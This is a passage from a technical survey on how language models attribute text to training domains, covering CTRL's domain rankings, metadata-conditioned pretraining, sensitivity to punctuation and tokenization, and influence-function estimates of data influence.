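*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for organisations that want to contribute training data but also be able to withdraw it. A public model with 7 billion parameters is trained first and then frozen. Each data owner trains only a set of feedforward experts to work alongside it. Only the news experts, for example, are trained on the news data, so deleting them completely removes that data's effect on the predictions.

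This guarantee applies to the dataset, which may not contain all the news. FlexOlmo's news and public data came from the same web crawl, and a classifier identified the news articles. Any article it missed stayed in the public data, and the model would keep what it had learned from that article after the news experts were removed.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news experts, the model did worse at writing news, and its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The loss was probably modest, since the public model alone scored 76.0 on the news-writing task and the full model scored 80.7. Another language model graded that task.

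An ability can also come from a domain with a different name, as when training on maths improves coding. The public model scored only 1.1 on coding tasks. Shi and colleagues continued training separate copies of it, each on a single dataset. The copy trained on code scored 21.0, and the copy trained on maths scored 15.8. The full model might therefore still write some code without its code expert, so it could be wrong to credit all of its code to the code domain.

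In FlexOlmo, a component called the router chooses four of the eight experts for each token at each layer. It tends to choose maths experts for mathematical text, but it also often chooses the public expert. FlexOlmo does not rank domains for a text. One could count the router's choices over a whole text, but this would measure which experts processed the tokens rather than how probable the text was under each domain.

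Shi and colleagues also tested whether the model would reproduce its training documents. They took 10,000 documents from the maths data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for the maths expert alone and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with that expert included. It was 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen the maths data, so a model can reproduce a document almost exactly without having learned from it. On inspection, the openings of the documents the public model reproduced seemed to leave only one likely continuation.

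### Web addresses as labels

Giving each domain its own parameters is practical for a few dozen domains, but not for the web's millions of sites. A label can be much more specific with almost no extra computation. MeCo, the method Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) present in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, puts the website's name in front of each document, such as en.wikipedia.org for any page of English Wikipedia. It includes the names for the first 90% of training and omits them for the last 10% so that the model also works without them.

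The main MeCo model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens. It averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 55.7 for a model trained without addresses. The model without addresses needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Adding addresses did not improve the prediction of held-out text, where perplexity was 13.3 with MeCo and 13.2 without it. Each result comes from a single training run.

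Gao and colleagues also tried hashed addresses, which are scrambled strings that keep a site's documents together without revealing its name, and topics that a language model had assigned. They conclude that labels mainly serve to group documents by source. If so, a label can help the model even when it doesn't describe what the documents contain.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, got a different result for topics. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, labelling 90% of the documents throughout training. They compared full web addresses, quality scores from 0 to 5, and 576 combinations of topic and format as labels. Only the addresses made the training text easier to predict. The model with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

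This advantage appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. The average score was then 47.8 with addresses in training and 46.7 without. With no examples in the prompt, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Fan and colleagues also tried to reproduce MeCo but found no improvement over ordinary training. They suggest the difference may come from the data, the models or the evaluation software.

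The two groups used different kinds of address, which may matter. The full address of a Wikipedia article on Bill Gates includes his name, so it reveals the subject before the text begins, while the website's name reveals only that the text is probably an encyclopedia article. If a full address makes a text much more probable, the cause could be the site or the other words in the address. A ranking of full addresses would mix the two effects, and would often favour an address that repeated the text's main words.

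Labels that are of little use in training can still change what a model does. Adding a suitable topic label at test time raised the average score of Fan and colleagues' topic-trained model from 46.7 to 47.5. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the model answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with no web address in the prompt, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model's parameters were the same in all three cases.

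Some evidence also suggests that training with labels can make a model worse at reading short, unlabelled texts. Fan and colleagues describe work by Higuchi and colleagues on artificial text, in which the labels gave the rules that had produced the text. Training with these labels helped only if the later prompt was long enough to reveal which rules applied, and it could do harm if the prompt was short. Presumably the labels reduced the model's need to learn to recognise the kind of text from a few words.

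Every CTRL training sequence began with a code, so CTRL may have the same weakness. But its ranking always supplies a code, and a model that relies heavily on its labels should show larger differences between them. MeCo's final training stage, which omits labels, makes the model more useful when no label is available but may make those differences smaller.

A label probably matters most at the start of a text, before the words show the text's source. In the earlier weight-loss example, a small difference per token grew into a tenfold difference over 256 tokens. If the difference per token shrinks as the text goes on, the total will be less than tenfold.

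None of the address studies tested attribution, though one could do so by giving these models a fixed text, swapping the addresses and comparing the probabilities. The papers instead report training speed, test scores and control over the output. The models also probably could not name a source when asked, because both groups excluded the addresses from the loss, so the models learned to use addresses without learning to predict them. Gao and colleagues found that including the addresses in the loss slightly lowered the test scores.

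### Detail, cost and removal

The designs differ in how finely they divide the data and in what it takes to rank or remove a domain.

| Design | What a domain is | Number of domains | Work needed to rank them | Removal without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Source | About 50 | One run per code | No |
| DEMix | Source | 8 | One run per expert | Partial, because of shared layers |
| Branch-Train-Merge | Source | Up to 64 | One run per model | Complete only if no other model inherited the data |
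| Clusters | Similar vocabulary | Up to 128 | A comparison of words | Possible, but not tested |
| FlexOlmo | Source or type of text | 8 | No single ranking | Complete for the dataset |
| Address labels | Website or page | As many as there are addresses | One run per address | No |

Storing separate parameters for each domain takes a lot of space. With eight domains, the largest DEMix model grows from 1.3 billion parameters to 7 billion, and the Branch-Train-Merge version has 10.4 billion. Fifty models of CTRL's size, one for each domain, would have 81.5 billion in total. Each expert also needs enough text to learn from, which is why adding clusters eventually made the predictions worse. A small forum such as r/joke would be a poor candidate for its own expert.

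Labels avoid both problems, since a new one adds a few tokens to the text and at most one entry to the vocabulary. But ranking them still takes one run per label, so ranking a million websites would take a million runs for every sentence. A user would first have to narrow the list in some other way. Removing a label also doesn't remove what the model learned from the text that carried it.

One could combine the two approaches by giving Reddit a single expert and using labels for the forums within it. This would let users switch off Reddit as a whole or rank its forums, but removing a single forum would require retraining the Reddit expert.

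## Why a full stop can change the attributed source

Keskar and colleagues used CTRL to rank source domains for two contradictory sentences about global warming, each with and without a full stop. The table lists the top three domains for each version. On the forum r/eli5, short for "Explain like I'm five", people explain complicated subjects in simple terms.

| Rank | "Global warming is a lie" | "Global warming is a lie." | "Global warming is a real phenomenon" | "Global warming is a real phenomenon." |
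|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | r/eli5 | r/unpopularopinion | r/eli5 | OpenWebText |
| Second | r/science | r/conspiracy | r/science | r/changemyview |
| Third | r/unpopularopinion | r/science | r/changemyview | r/science |

Without a full stop, the two sentences have the same first- and second-place domains, even though they contradict each other. Adding a full stop removes r/eli5 from the top three for both. For the "lie" sentence, r/unpopularopinion moves from third place to first, and r/conspiracy enters in second. For the "real phenomenon" sentence, OpenWebText, the general collection of web pages, moves from outside the top three to first.

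Each full stop replaces only one of the three domains, and r/science appears in all four lists. Keskar and colleagues did not publish perplexities for these prompts, so r/eli5 may have led by a lot or by almost nothing. The perplexities they published for other examples show how small a change can be enough to alter the attributed source.

### What one token does to the margin

CTRL's probability for a token depends only on the code and the tokens before it, so adding a token at the end leaves all the earlier scores unchanged. For a text x and two domains a and b with equal priors, the margin is

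M(x) = log p(x|a) − log p(x|b)

Adding a token t gives

M(xt) = M(x) + log p(t|x, a) − log p(t|x, b)

The order reverses if t favours b by more than the lead that a already had.

In the earlier weight-loss example, Diet led Weight by about 0.009 nats per token, or 0.07 nats over eight tokens (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). Suppose the next token has a probability of 0.100 under Diet and 0.108 under Weight. This 8% difference subtracts 0.077 nats from Diet's lead and puts Weight first.

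An even smaller difference would change the source attributed to the definition of anarchism, because a token 4% more probable under News than under Wikipedia would move News ahead. The attribution of the question about unpaid rent is harder to change, since the extra token would have to be about 3.3 times as probable under Finance as under Legal. For "I love God", it would have to be about nine times as probable under Atheism as under Christianity.

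Two forums could easily differ by 8% in how often they end a sentence with a full stop. CTRL's published samples for Reddit forums often begin with a post's title. The model wrote "I have a question about my credit score." with a full stop under the personal finance code, and "How to get a free credit report" without one under the frugal living code. Two samples are too few to show how often each ending occurs.

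### The full stop may replace a token

The calculation above assumes that the full stop only adds a token at the end. In CTRL it probably changes the last word's token as well. Hugging Face's code for CTRL's tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, first splits the text only at spaces and line breaks, so it treats "lie." as one word. If the vocabulary has a token for "lie.", the tokenizer uses it. Otherwise it splits the word into pieces, perhaps "lie" and ".", and marks the first piece to show that the word continues. In both cases, the ordinary token for the complete word "lie" no longer appears.

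The two versions therefore share only the tokens of "Global warming is a". As an invented example, suppose this opening is equally probable under the codes for r/eli5 and r/conspiracy. Suppose also that the token "lie" has a probability of 0.002 under r/eli5 and 0.001 under r/conspiracy, while "lie." has 0.001 and 0.003. The version without the full stop is then twice as probable under r/eli5 as under r/conspiracy, but adding the full stop makes it three times as probable under r/conspiracy.

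If Salesforce split the training text in the same way, the ordinary token for "lie" would hardly ever have come at the end of a punctuated sentence. It would mostly have come before a space, as in "Global warming is a lie that...". This fits Salesforce's explanation that the version with a full stop is a simple declarative sentence, while the version without one is the start of a sentence that may continue. It might also explain the change in ranking, because people asking for an explanation may mention the claim halfway through a sentence, while people stating an unpopular opinion may end the sentence there.

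The same rule makes the token counts in the worked examples less certain. "I lost 10 lbs! Feeling great!" has six words when split at spaces. If "lbs!" and "great!" are single tokens, it has six tokens instead of eight, and the margin falls to 0.054. A token only 6% more probable under Weight would then reverse the order.

Newer models also have this problem. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a test on 164 programming problems, with different combinations of spaces, tabs and line breaks added to the end of each prompt. These endings change where one token stops and the next begins. A model with 7 billion parameters and an ordinary tokenizer solved between 0% and 34.15% of the problems, depending on the ending. Its score fell to almost zero when the prompt ended with two line breaks or with a space and then a line break.

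*Mind the Gap* (2025) measures the effect on multiple-choice questions, where a program compares the probabilities of the answer letters. The space before the letter can be a separate token or part of the letter's token. Combining the space and letter into one token raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, from 61.5% to 63.9% on a broad knowledge test called MMLU. It also reduced the model's calibration error from 2.58 to 0.50. Changing how the space was tokenized made more difference than changing the labels or order of the answers.

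### Short texts and similar domains

A longer text usually gives a more secure ranking, but how much more depends on how different the domains are. Each token shifts the margin towards one domain or the other. Suppose that in texts from domain a, the average token favours a by μ, with a standard deviation of σ. If the tokens are independent, a text of n tokens has an expected margin of nμ with a standard deviation of σ√n. The expected margin grows faster than the standard deviation, so the right domain eventually ranks first. For the expected margin to be at least two standard deviations, n must be at least 4σ²/μ².

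The table applies this to four pairs of domains from CTRL's published examples, assuming that the lead per token in each example is typical of texts from the winning domain. The value of σ, 0.3, is invented. The last two columns show how often the wrong domain would lead if the margins followed a normal distribution.

| Domains | Average lead per token | Wrong at 8 tokens | Wrong at 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
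| Diet over Weight | 0.009 | 47% | 31% |
| Horror over Scary | 0.037 | 37% | 3% |
| Legal over Finance | 0.149 | 8% | Almost never |
| Christianity over Atheism | 0.741 | Almost never | Almost never |

With these numbers, separating Legal from Finance would take 17 tokens, and separating Diet from Weight would take about 4,400, far more than in the sequences CTRL was trained on. The second figure is probably too low, because real tokens are not independent and the lead per token may shrink as a text goes on.

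CTRL's roughly 50 domains include several pairs of similar forums, so the top two domains should often have close scores. Close scores matter most for single sentences, because a lead can build up over a longer text. If the question about unpaid rent continued for 80 tokens with the same lead per token, a final full stop would have to be about 150,000 times as probable under Finance as under the leading domain to put Finance first.

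A full stop in the middle of a text can have a larger effect, because it is part of the context for every later token. Models also seem to use punctuation to store information about the preceding text. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reconstruct the text before a token from a model's internal representation of that token alone. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and small words such as "the", and worst from nouns. When they removed the punctuation from a test with long passages, Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 42.0% to 37.7%.

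This use of punctuation varies between models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 still performed well when all tokens except full stops and question marks were set to zero in the later layers. In Google's Gemma, no layer had punctuation that was both necessary and sufficient for the task. CTRL's design is close to GPT-2's, so it may depend on full stops in a similar way, but nobody appears to have checked.

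### Formatting effects in newer models

Most recent research on small changes to prompts measures how well models answer questions. It ranks models, not domains, so it is only an analogy for a ranking of domains. But it can show whether larger and better-trained models are still sensitive to changes like an added full stop.

Small changes to a prompt affect some models much more than others. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the wording or format of test questions without changing the correct answers. A single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. The change most like an added full stop was padding, which puts spaces, line breaks or quotation marks at the beginning or end of a prompt. In its worst form, padding lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points, but that of Claude Opus 4.5 by only 1.9 and GPT-5 by 0.8. Typing errors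 and other changes to words lowered the scores of these two commercial models more, by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively.

A separator can also affect whether a model agrees with an opinion. *What's the Difference?* (2025) describes an experiment with 500 opinion questions. With a line break as the separator, the model disagreed with about half of the opinions, and adding spaces made little difference. With two vertical bars instead, it disagreed with 92%.

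Other results suggest that models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *PromptPrism* (2025) compares five separators, with scores between 51.3 and 57.1, and finds no statistically significant difference. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested models with 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of science questions, one Gemma model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions when a program chose the answer with the highest probability. With this scoring method, the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts was only 0.30. The correlation rose to 0.92 when another language model judged the written answers instead.

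This is reassuring for people who use language models to answer questions, but not for domain attribution. A written answer can stay the same when its probability changes, and a judge can recognise the same answer in different words. CTRL's ranking has no written answer to judge because it only compares probabilities, the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues found unstable.

### Does the ranking say anything about the claim?

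"Global warming is a lie" makes the same claim with or without a full stop, so a ranking that identified the claim's source would give the same result for both versions. The ranking gives different results, so it does not identify the source of the claim.

The example alone is not enough to support this argument. Scales that show 70.1 kg and then 70.2 kg are still measuring weight. If r/eli5 and r/unpopularopinion were nearly tied, the reversal might be a small measurement error of the same kind. Without the missing perplexities, we cannot rule this out.

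The four prompts illustrate a problem that comes from how CTRL calculates the score. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens and gives a full stop the same weight as "lie" or "warming". It never separates the claim from the words and punctuation that express it, so even a ranking that stayed the same after a change in punctuation could be the result of style.

The ranking should arguably change, because punctuation is evidence about where a text comes from. Suppose a claim appears equally often on two forums, in the same words, but ends with a full stop 60% of the time on forum A and 90% on forum B. With equal priors, the posterior for A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.40 if there is a full stop, and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80 if there is none. A perfect classifier would therefore attribute the version with a full stop to B and the version without one to A, and it would be less accurate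 if it ignored the full stop.

The objection is right about the text, but it supports the conclusion about the claim. The claim appears equally often in the two forums in the example, so the change from 0.40 to 0.80 comes entirely from their users' punctuation habits. The posterior correctly identifies which forum is more likely to be the source of the exact string, but it is not evidence about which forum's users believe the claim or where the claim began.

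A calculation about the claim itself would have to include all the ways of stating it. If X is the set of texts that make the claim, the posterior would be

p(c | claim) ∝ p(c) × Σ p(x|c), summed over every x in X

In the example, the sum is 0.6 + 0.4 for forum A and 0.9 + 0.1 for forum B, so each forum gets 0.5 with or without the full stop. Nobody can list every way of saying that global warming is a lie, but summing over a varied set of paraphrases would roughly estimate how likely each domain is to state the claim. That is closer to what many users probably think the ranking already shows.

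### A test with known sources

CTRL's prompts have no known source, so we cannot tell from them whether a change in ranking made the attribution better or worse. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a test that changes the wording while keeping a known source fixed. The test ranks documents rather than domains, but it measures how well attribution survives such changes.

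They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places, events and other things, which the tested models' earlier training should not have covered. They then continued the pretraining of nine open models, with between about 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the articles and rewritten versions of them. Each article had five test questions with short answers, and the training text did not include these questions.

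Each model answered the questions under five conditions:

- **Clean:** the original question.
- **Obfuscate:** unrelated words replace many of the important words, with a key that preserves the meaning.
- **RolePlay:** the question is part of a scene or comes from a character.
- **NoiseInjection:** irrelevant text surrounds the question.
- **Indirect:** the question refers to its subject in a roundabout way or requires several steps.

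The attribution method received the model's answer, sometimes with the original question, and ranked the documents by how likely they were to support the answer. The main measure was Recall@10, the percentage of answers with a correct source among the top ten documents. A paraphrase of the source article also counted as correct.

The collection also contained anti-documents, which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed to answer the questions. An anti-document never counts as a correct source, but a method that measures only text similarity would rank it highly, just as a ranking based on style can confuse two similar forums.

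Li and colleagues compared eleven existing retrieval methods, most of which rank documents by their similarity to the answer in wording or meaning. They also tested two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison of the model's internal states and needs no supervised training. ScoringModel is a small neural network trained to give a response r a higher score s with its source D⁺ than with other documents D. Its loss for each response is

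L = −log [exp s(r, D⁺) / (exp s(r, D⁺) + Σ exp s(r, D))]

The fraction has the same form as a posterior, with documents in place of domains. The sum covers unrelated documents, similar documents and anti-documents, so this training directly penalises a high score for a wrong source, which CTRL's training does not do.

The table gives the average Recall@10 over the nine models.

| Condition | Best retrieval method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
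|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Obfuscate | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| RolePlay | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| NoiseInjection | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel did better than the best retrieval method in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and condition, even though the comparison favored retrieval by using the best of the eleven methods for each combination. But ScoringModel's score fell from 77.2 on clean questions to an average of 46.0 on the changed ones, and to 17.7 on indirect questions, so a test with only clean questions would have made it look much more reliable.

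Some of this fall may come from the model's answers rather than the attribution methods, because changing a question can also change the answer. If an indirect question leads the model to guess, there may be no article that supports the answer, and even a perfect method would fail. The results therefore measure the whole process from question to answer to source, of which attribution is only the last part.

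Li and colleagues trained versions of ScoringModel on the model's internal states, on the text of the question and answer, and on both. The text worked best for clean questions, but for obfuscated questions the internal states gave more than three times the Recall@10 of the text. This suggests that the internal states depend less on the exact words.

CTRL's method would be of little use on this test. All the articles imitate Wikipedia's style, so it would probably put most of them in the same domain. Finding the right article requires matching the facts. Even then, as Li and colleagues warn, a high rank does not prove that the document caused the answer.

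### Checking whether a ranking holds

A user can test a domain attribution before relying on it by making small changes to the text and checking whether the same domain still ranks first. This test requires access to the model's probabilities but no retraining.

1. Write about twenty versions of the text. Some should differ only in punctuation, capital letters or spacing, and others should be paraphrases. Check that they all make the same claim.
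2. Run every version under every code. For CTRL, twenty versions and 50 codes require 1,000 forward passes, each on a short text.
3. Record the winning domain and the margin for each version, using the tokenizer's actual token count.
4. Report how often the original winner stays first, along with the smallest and largest margins. Give separate results for punctuation changes and paraphrases.
5. If the winner changes too often, report that the ranking is unstable and do not name a top domain.

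Romanou and colleagues found that rewording by a language model usually affected scores much less than typing errors did. They suggest this may be because a language model makes the wording more standard. Twenty paraphrases from the same model might therefore have a similar style and make a ranking look more stable than it is. Including paraphrases written by several people would be better.

The threshold in the last step is a matter of judgement. Requiring the same winner in at least 90% of versions would be a reasonable start, but twenty versions give only a rough estimate. Even if all twenty have the same winner, the true rate of change could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, assuming the versions are a random sample of possible rewordings. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) uses a similar approach for test scores, reporting the range between a model's best and worst prompt formats with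 a confidence interval from repeatedly resampling the data.

Combining near-duplicate domains before checking for changes also helps. If the winner alternates between Diet and Weight, neither forum is a stable answer, but "a weight-loss forum" might be. The program can add the two posteriors and treat the pair as one domain. The user should choose these groups in advance, because combining enough domains afterwards can make almost any ranking stable.

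To check the method on a whole collection of texts, one could adapt a calculation from Romanou and colleagues. They divide the variation in a model's test results into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. For domain attribution, let M be the margin between two fixed domains, such as Legal and Finance. Its variance can be divided in the same way:

Var(M) = variance between texts + average variance between versions of the same text

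If the second part is a large share of the total, the score depends heavily on how each text is phrased. Romanou and colleagues found that changes in phrasing accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's results. No comparable figure exists for CTRL.

The four global-warming prompts are a very small example of this procedure, with two versions of each claim. The top domain changes between versions for both claims, so neither has a stable one. The strongest result that holds for every version is that r/science is in the top three.

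## What it means for a domain to influence a text

"Influence" can mean the effect of the domain label in front of a text or the effect of the domain's data on the model during training. A domain can have a lot of one kind of influence and none of the other. A first-place ranking for Legal, even one that holds however anyone rewords the sentence, therefore does not establish that posts from the legal-advice forum caused the model to write it.

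### Changing the label and changing the data

In the caption to their table of examples, Keskar and colleagues describe the ranking as a measure of "how much each domain token influences a given sequence". This is a claim about labels. The model and the text stay fixed, and only the code changes. For two codes a and b,

label influence = log p(x | a, θ) − log p(x | b, θ)

where θ stands for the trained model's parameters. If a and b are the two best-scoring codes, this is the margin. With equal priors it is also the logarithm of the ratio between their posteriors, so the whole ranking follows from label influence.

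Salesforce's claim about the training data that "most influenced" a text depends instead on what would have happened with different data. If D is the full dataset and D₋ⱼ is the same dataset without domain j, then

data influence of domain j = log p(x | c, θ(D)) − log p(x | c, θ(D₋ⱼ))

where θ(D) stands for the parameters that result from training on D. Here the code c stays the same and the model changes. A positive value means that the domain made the text more probable. The code must be one that both models have learned. A model trained without the legal forum would never have seen the code Legal, so its probabilities under that code would mean very little.

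The first formula contains only θ(D), so we cannot learn what θ(D₋ⱼ) would be by switching codes. The effect of a code might be a good substitute for the effect of its data if each code had its own part of the model. But CTRL's domains share all parameters except a vector of 1,280 numbers for each code, so training on a sequence from Wikipedia also changes the probabilities under Legal.

Some of CTRL's samples seem to combine what it learned from different domains. Keskar and colleagues gave it the code Diet, for the low-carbohydrate forum, and a prompt in the format of the translation data. The model wrote alternating English and German sentences about losing weight. Presumably few people on that forum write in German, so CTRL probably learned its German from the translation data and German Wikipedia. When given the code for a politics forum and a French prompt, the model continued in French,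 although Keskar and colleagues found no examples of that combination in the training data.

They also attribute the German sample's coherence over several lines to the Diet forum, because the forum's examples had multiple lines while the translation data consisted of shuffled single lines. This is a plausible claim about data influence, but testing it would mean retraining the model with the forum's lines shuffled too.

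### A model that only counts

Both kinds of influence are easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose domains A and B contain 100 sentences each, and the model gives every sentence a probability equal to its share of the training data. Given a domain's code, the probability is instead the sentence's share of that domain. The table shows the probabilities of one sentence under two versions of the data.

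| | Ten times in A, ten times in B | Ten times in A only |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with all the data | 20/200 = 0.10 | 10/200 = 0.05 |
| Probability without A | 10/100 = 0.10 | 0 |
| Probability without B | 10/100 = 0.10 | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| Posterior of A | 0.5 | 1 |
| Posterior of B | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first version, each domain has zero data influence. Removing either one leaves the sentence's probability unchanged, because the sentence still makes up a tenth of the remaining data. The posterior is nevertheless split evenly between the domains, which could be misread as each contributing half of the sentence's probability.

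In the second version, B has a posterior of zero, yet removing it doubles the sentence's probability because B's 100 other sentences no longer count toward the total. B's data influence is log 0.05 − log 0.10 = −0.69. The ranking is correct about A, since the sentence would have zero probability without it.

The doubling also depends on what, if anything, replaces B. If B is replaced with 100 sentences from elsewhere, none of them the sentence in question, that sentence's probability stays at 0.05. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish between removing data, changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture, and warn that an estimate of one effect does not justify conclusions about another. So "the influence of B" has no definite value unless we specify what would replace B.

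The removal rows use the model without codes. The model with codes keeps a separate count for each domain, so removing B would leave p(x|A) at 0.10. Each domain's data would affect only the probabilities under its own code, which would make label influence a good guide to data influence, but CTRL does not separate its domains this way.

### A Wikipedia fact in a forum's style

Suppose a model generates "Not a lawyer, but the only state with a one-chamber legislature is Nebraska." Suppose also that only Wikipedia contains the fact about Nebraska in the training data, while posts on the legal forum often begin with "Not a lawyer, but". The ranking adds up the scores of all the tokens, so the opening words could easily put Legal first.

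The next table gives invented log-probabilities for the text, given the code for the personal finance forum, from three models trained on different data. All three models have learned this code.

| Training data | Words before "Nebraska" | "Nebraska" | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −30.0 | −0.5 | −30.5 |
| Everything except Wikipedia | −31.0 | −4.6 | −35.6 |
| Everything except the legal forum | −45.0 | −0.7 | −45.7 |

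Removing Wikipedia lowers the probability of "Nebraska" from about 0.6 to 0.01, so the model has lost the fact and would probably name another state. Removing the legal forum lowers it only to 0.5. The fact therefore depends on Wikipedia, even though the legal forum ranks first.

For the whole text, though, the legal forum has the larger data influence, 15.2 against 5.1, because most of the tokens carry its style. Someone who scored only the complete sentence would still make the mistake, even with retraining. To find out which domain the model learned the fact from, one has to score "Nebraska" separately, given the words before it.

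Real facts are harder to remove than this one. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding or removing documents relevant to a fact had a consistent effect on whether a model learned it, but that removing them did not always prevent learning. One reason may be that another domain contains the same fact. If a page in OpenWebText also mentions Nebraska's legislature, removing either Wikipedia or OpenWebText alone might change very little. Each domain would then have a data influence near zero, even though removing both would lose the fact.

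A model may also learn a fact from sentences that never state it in full. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers removed facts from a model's training text in one language. After they deleted the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of each fact, one measure of recall was still 30.1%. Deleting every sentence that mentioned the subject lowered it to 24.4%, close to the base model's 24.1%. Removing a similar amount of other text barely changed accuracy. Forum posts that mention Nebraska without describing its legislature could therefore contribute to the model's answer.

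### Removing a domain and retraining

The direct way to measure a domain's influence is to train one model with it and another without it. CTRL took two weeks to train, so leaving out each of 50 domains in turn would take about 100 weeks on the original hardware. Repeating every run five times to average out random variation would take nearly ten years. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) also describes retraining for every candidate mixture of sources as often infeasible, and suggests training a second model to predict performance from each source's share of the data.

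Recent retraining experiments have mostly removed selected sentences or documents. No 2025 or 2026 study seems to have removed whole sources from the training data of a model like CTRL and compared the results with the model's posteriors. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports one of the better-controlled experiments on smaller groups of text. The researchers used influence functions, a method explained below, to find sentences that help a model learn a grammatical rule without containing direct examples of it. They removed these sentences and retrained the model from the same starting parameters, with the rest of the data in the same order.

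Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained models without selected facts and grammatical phenomena. They tested 15 grammatical phenomena in each of five models. In all 75 cases, accuracy fell more than when they removed a matching random group of training examples. The median loss was 11.4 percentage points on the phenomenon in question and 0.3 on the others. They also removed sentences chosen by BM25, a standard word-matching method, and concluded that similar wording does not by itself make a sentence important for training.

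The DEMix experiments described earlier removed whole sources, which raised the smallest model's loss by about 0.52 nats per token on the missing domain. DEMix also ranked all eight sources correctly. These results are some evidence that the top-ranked domain is a reasonable guess at the most influential one when a text is typical of its source in both style and content. They do not cover generated text that combines one source's facts with another's style, where the guess is most likely to fail.

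### Estimating the effect from gradients

An influence function estimates data influence without retraining. It uses gradients, which are lists with one number per parameter showing how fast a text's loss would change if that parameter changed. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on a text x, which is −log p(x|c, θ). For one of N training texts, z, the estimated influence on x is

I(z, x) = (1/N) × ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

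Reading the product from right to left:

1. ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the training text. It gives the direction in which the parameters would start to move if z no longer held them in place.
2. H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. The parameters move further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.
3. ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on x.

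The factor 1/N is there because z is only one text among N. A positive result means that removing z would make x less probable, so the sign agrees with the earlier definition of data influence. For a whole domain, one adds the results for all its texts:

I(Dⱼ, x) = Σ I(z, x), summed over every z in Dⱼ

The counting model illustrates how well this works. In the version where the sentence appears only in A, its probability, 0.05, can serve as the model's single parameter. The method predicts that removing one of B's sentences will raise this probability by 0.00025. The true rise is 10/199 − 10/200, or about 0.000251, so the estimate is very close. Adding up the predictions for all 100 of B's sentences gives a rise of 0.025, which is half the true rise of 0.05 from removing them all.

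In this model, the predicted change equals the true change multiplied by the share of the data that remains. The estimate would capture 98% of the effect of a domain with 2% of the data, but only half the effect of a domain with half the data. It falls short because the method extends the slope at the current mixture in a straight line, while the true curve gets steeper as more data is removed.

The sum can also obscure the influence of individual sentences in a domain. In the version where the sentence appears ten times in each domain, removing one of A's copies lowers the sentence's probability by about 0.0045, and removing one of A's other 90 sentences raises it by about 0.0005. These effects cancel exactly when summed over A, so the domain has no influence even though every sentence in it has some.

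Computing H⁻¹ exactly is infeasible for a large model. CTRL's Hessian, for example, would have about 2.7 quintillion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) therefore uses a simpler matrix, the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, with a small constant added along the diagonal so that the inverse exists. Researchers have used such approximations on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

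### Adding up the influence of a large group

A domain may contain millions of texts, so it matters whether the sum is still useful for large groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and compared the estimated effect of removing each group with the result of retraining without it.

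The estimates were often badly wrong in size, and usually too small, as in the counting model. But they ranked the effects very well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 between estimated and actual effects. Someone could therefore still use them to find which domain matters most, even when they are wrong about how much it matters.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the data. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial examples in which the estimate had the opposite sign from a close approximation to the true effect. In other examples, each group consisted of copies of a single training example, and the estimate was too small by factors that varied widely between groups, so it ranked the groups in the wrong order. The error is largest when few other examples resemble the removed ones, so it might be larger for a small forum with unusual content than for a collection of general news.

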